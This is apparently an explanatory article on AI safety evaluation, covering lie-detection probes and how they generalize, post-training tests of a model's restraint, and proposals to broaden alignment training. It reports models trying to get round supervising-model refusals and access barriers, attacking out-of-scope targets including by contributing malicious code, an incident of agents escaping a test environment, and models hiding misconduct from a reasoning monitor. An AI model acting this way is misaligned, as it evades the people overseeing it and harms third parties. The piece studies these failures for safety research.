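The first three probes look equally good in the original test. An AUC near zero in the last column means the probe ranked almost every false answer above the true one, so it was apparently tracking obedience to instructions. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test.

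The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' probe. They acknowledge that its perfect score on the rule-breaking test is not surprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its success with the characters is better evidence, since those answers were not in the training data. But on another language model, an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for misleading clues and still had an AUC of 0.171 when both answers followed a character's instructions. There are evidently other misleading clues that nobody has identified, and the new probe may depend on some of them.

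Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested lie-detection probes on familiar and unfamiliar types of lie. They trained the probes on lies that models were instructed to tell about simple statements. No statement appeared in both the training and test sets. With the most data and full access to the activations, the average AUC was 0.99 on new statements and 0.67 on other types of lie. For one type, in which a model gives a different answer under pressure than under neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

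More training examples raised the score on familiar lies but, for probes with access to activations, slightly lowered the average score on unfamiliar ones. A developer who looked only at the held-out score would keep adding examples, believing the detector was improving. The score of 0.99 supports a claim about one kind of instructed lie, but it would be a poor reason to trust the detector with a model that lies without being instructed to.

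### New tests of GPT-6 Astra

Developers can reduce the risk of testing on familiar cases by building tests after training. OpenAI did this for two tests of GPT-6 Astra. In a third test, it placed an off-limits server near an extremely difficult hacking exercise to see whether the model would attack the server to get the answer. OpenAI based this test on an earlier incident in which its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it built no training tasks specifically to match the test, but that training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

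| What counts as a failure | When OpenAI built the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a refusal by a supervising model | After Astra's training | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or an access barrier | After Astra's training | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking the planted server | After the Hugging Face incident | 55.4% | 0% |

These are good results on situations that Astra had probably not met in exactly this form, and they are some evidence that its training carried over. But a new test can still resemble the training tasks, and penalties for unauthorised actions in other tasks are fairly close preparation for a test of unauthorised actions. OpenAI also changed many things between the two models compared here, including the data for the first stage of training, so the difference in their results doesn't isolate the effect of any one kind of safety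 training.

OpenAI warns that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in the same system card, confirms this. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model went after targets outside the exercise, for example by contributing malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's planted-server test also checked whether the model would attack the wrong target during a hard exercise, but its results were very different.

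The institute's result is also uncertain, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the risk to real users is lower. The institute did not yet know whether this was the case.

OpenAI's reruns of staff coding tasks provide evidence from more ordinary work. Across 54,218 tasks, a monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. In the runs where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

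However, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. Astra is less likely to reveal misconduct in its reasoning, so part of the fall could be due to failures the monitor missed. The comparison would be stronger if people who couldn't see the reasoning had also checked a random sample of the actions. Even then, it would only cover use by OpenAI's own engineers, and the company notes that its customers' tasks come from a different distribution.

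Incidents outside the planned tests can also change an assessment. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Training on the scenarios that tests need

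If models behave badly in situations unlike their training, one remedy is to train them on more situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including situations well beyond the tasks developers expect in the next release. A model might practise what to do when a user argues persuasively that it should copy itself out of its developer's control, when an argument suggests that its real goal is not to be helpful, or when it could steer people towards a world they would probably like better. Developers would also vary the surrounding details so that the model learned to decide without relying on them.

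The essay compares this with teaching a network to recognise forks. If the training images include forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but lies between familiar cases. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is much further from the training data. Broader training places more of the important cases between familiar ones. The author expects this to help as one measure among several, but acknowledges that little research has tested it directly on alignment. Broader training could also give false confidence if a model learned to state the right goals while the rest of its training taught it to pursue others.

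One commenter objected that the held-out set is "the whole hard part". Once developers have trained a model to refuse to copy itself, testing it on that measures performance on a familiar task. Each dangerous situation they add to training also leaves one fewer for testing the model on situations it hasn't practised. The commenter also believed that Anthropic had tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had mainly made the model better at recognising tests. The essay's author accepted this as bad news and suggested that the examples may have been too few and too alike. Neither offered evidence that would settle the cause.

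Training a model to refuse requests to copy itself spoils a test, but it is still useful if users will really make such requests. A sensible compromise is to keep whole families of situations out of training, as evaluators do with data from whole hospitals. OpenAI does this in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacking program that OpenAI did not use to generate training data.

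Developers could also train one version of a model without a certain family of situations, test it on that family, and then train the final model on everything. If the first version does well, that would suggest that the training method generalizes, but it would not directly measure the final model. Training an extra version of a large model would be expensive, and the held-out situations could all still look like tests. Random checks of real use are better evidence on that last problem, but they are only possible once the model is in use.
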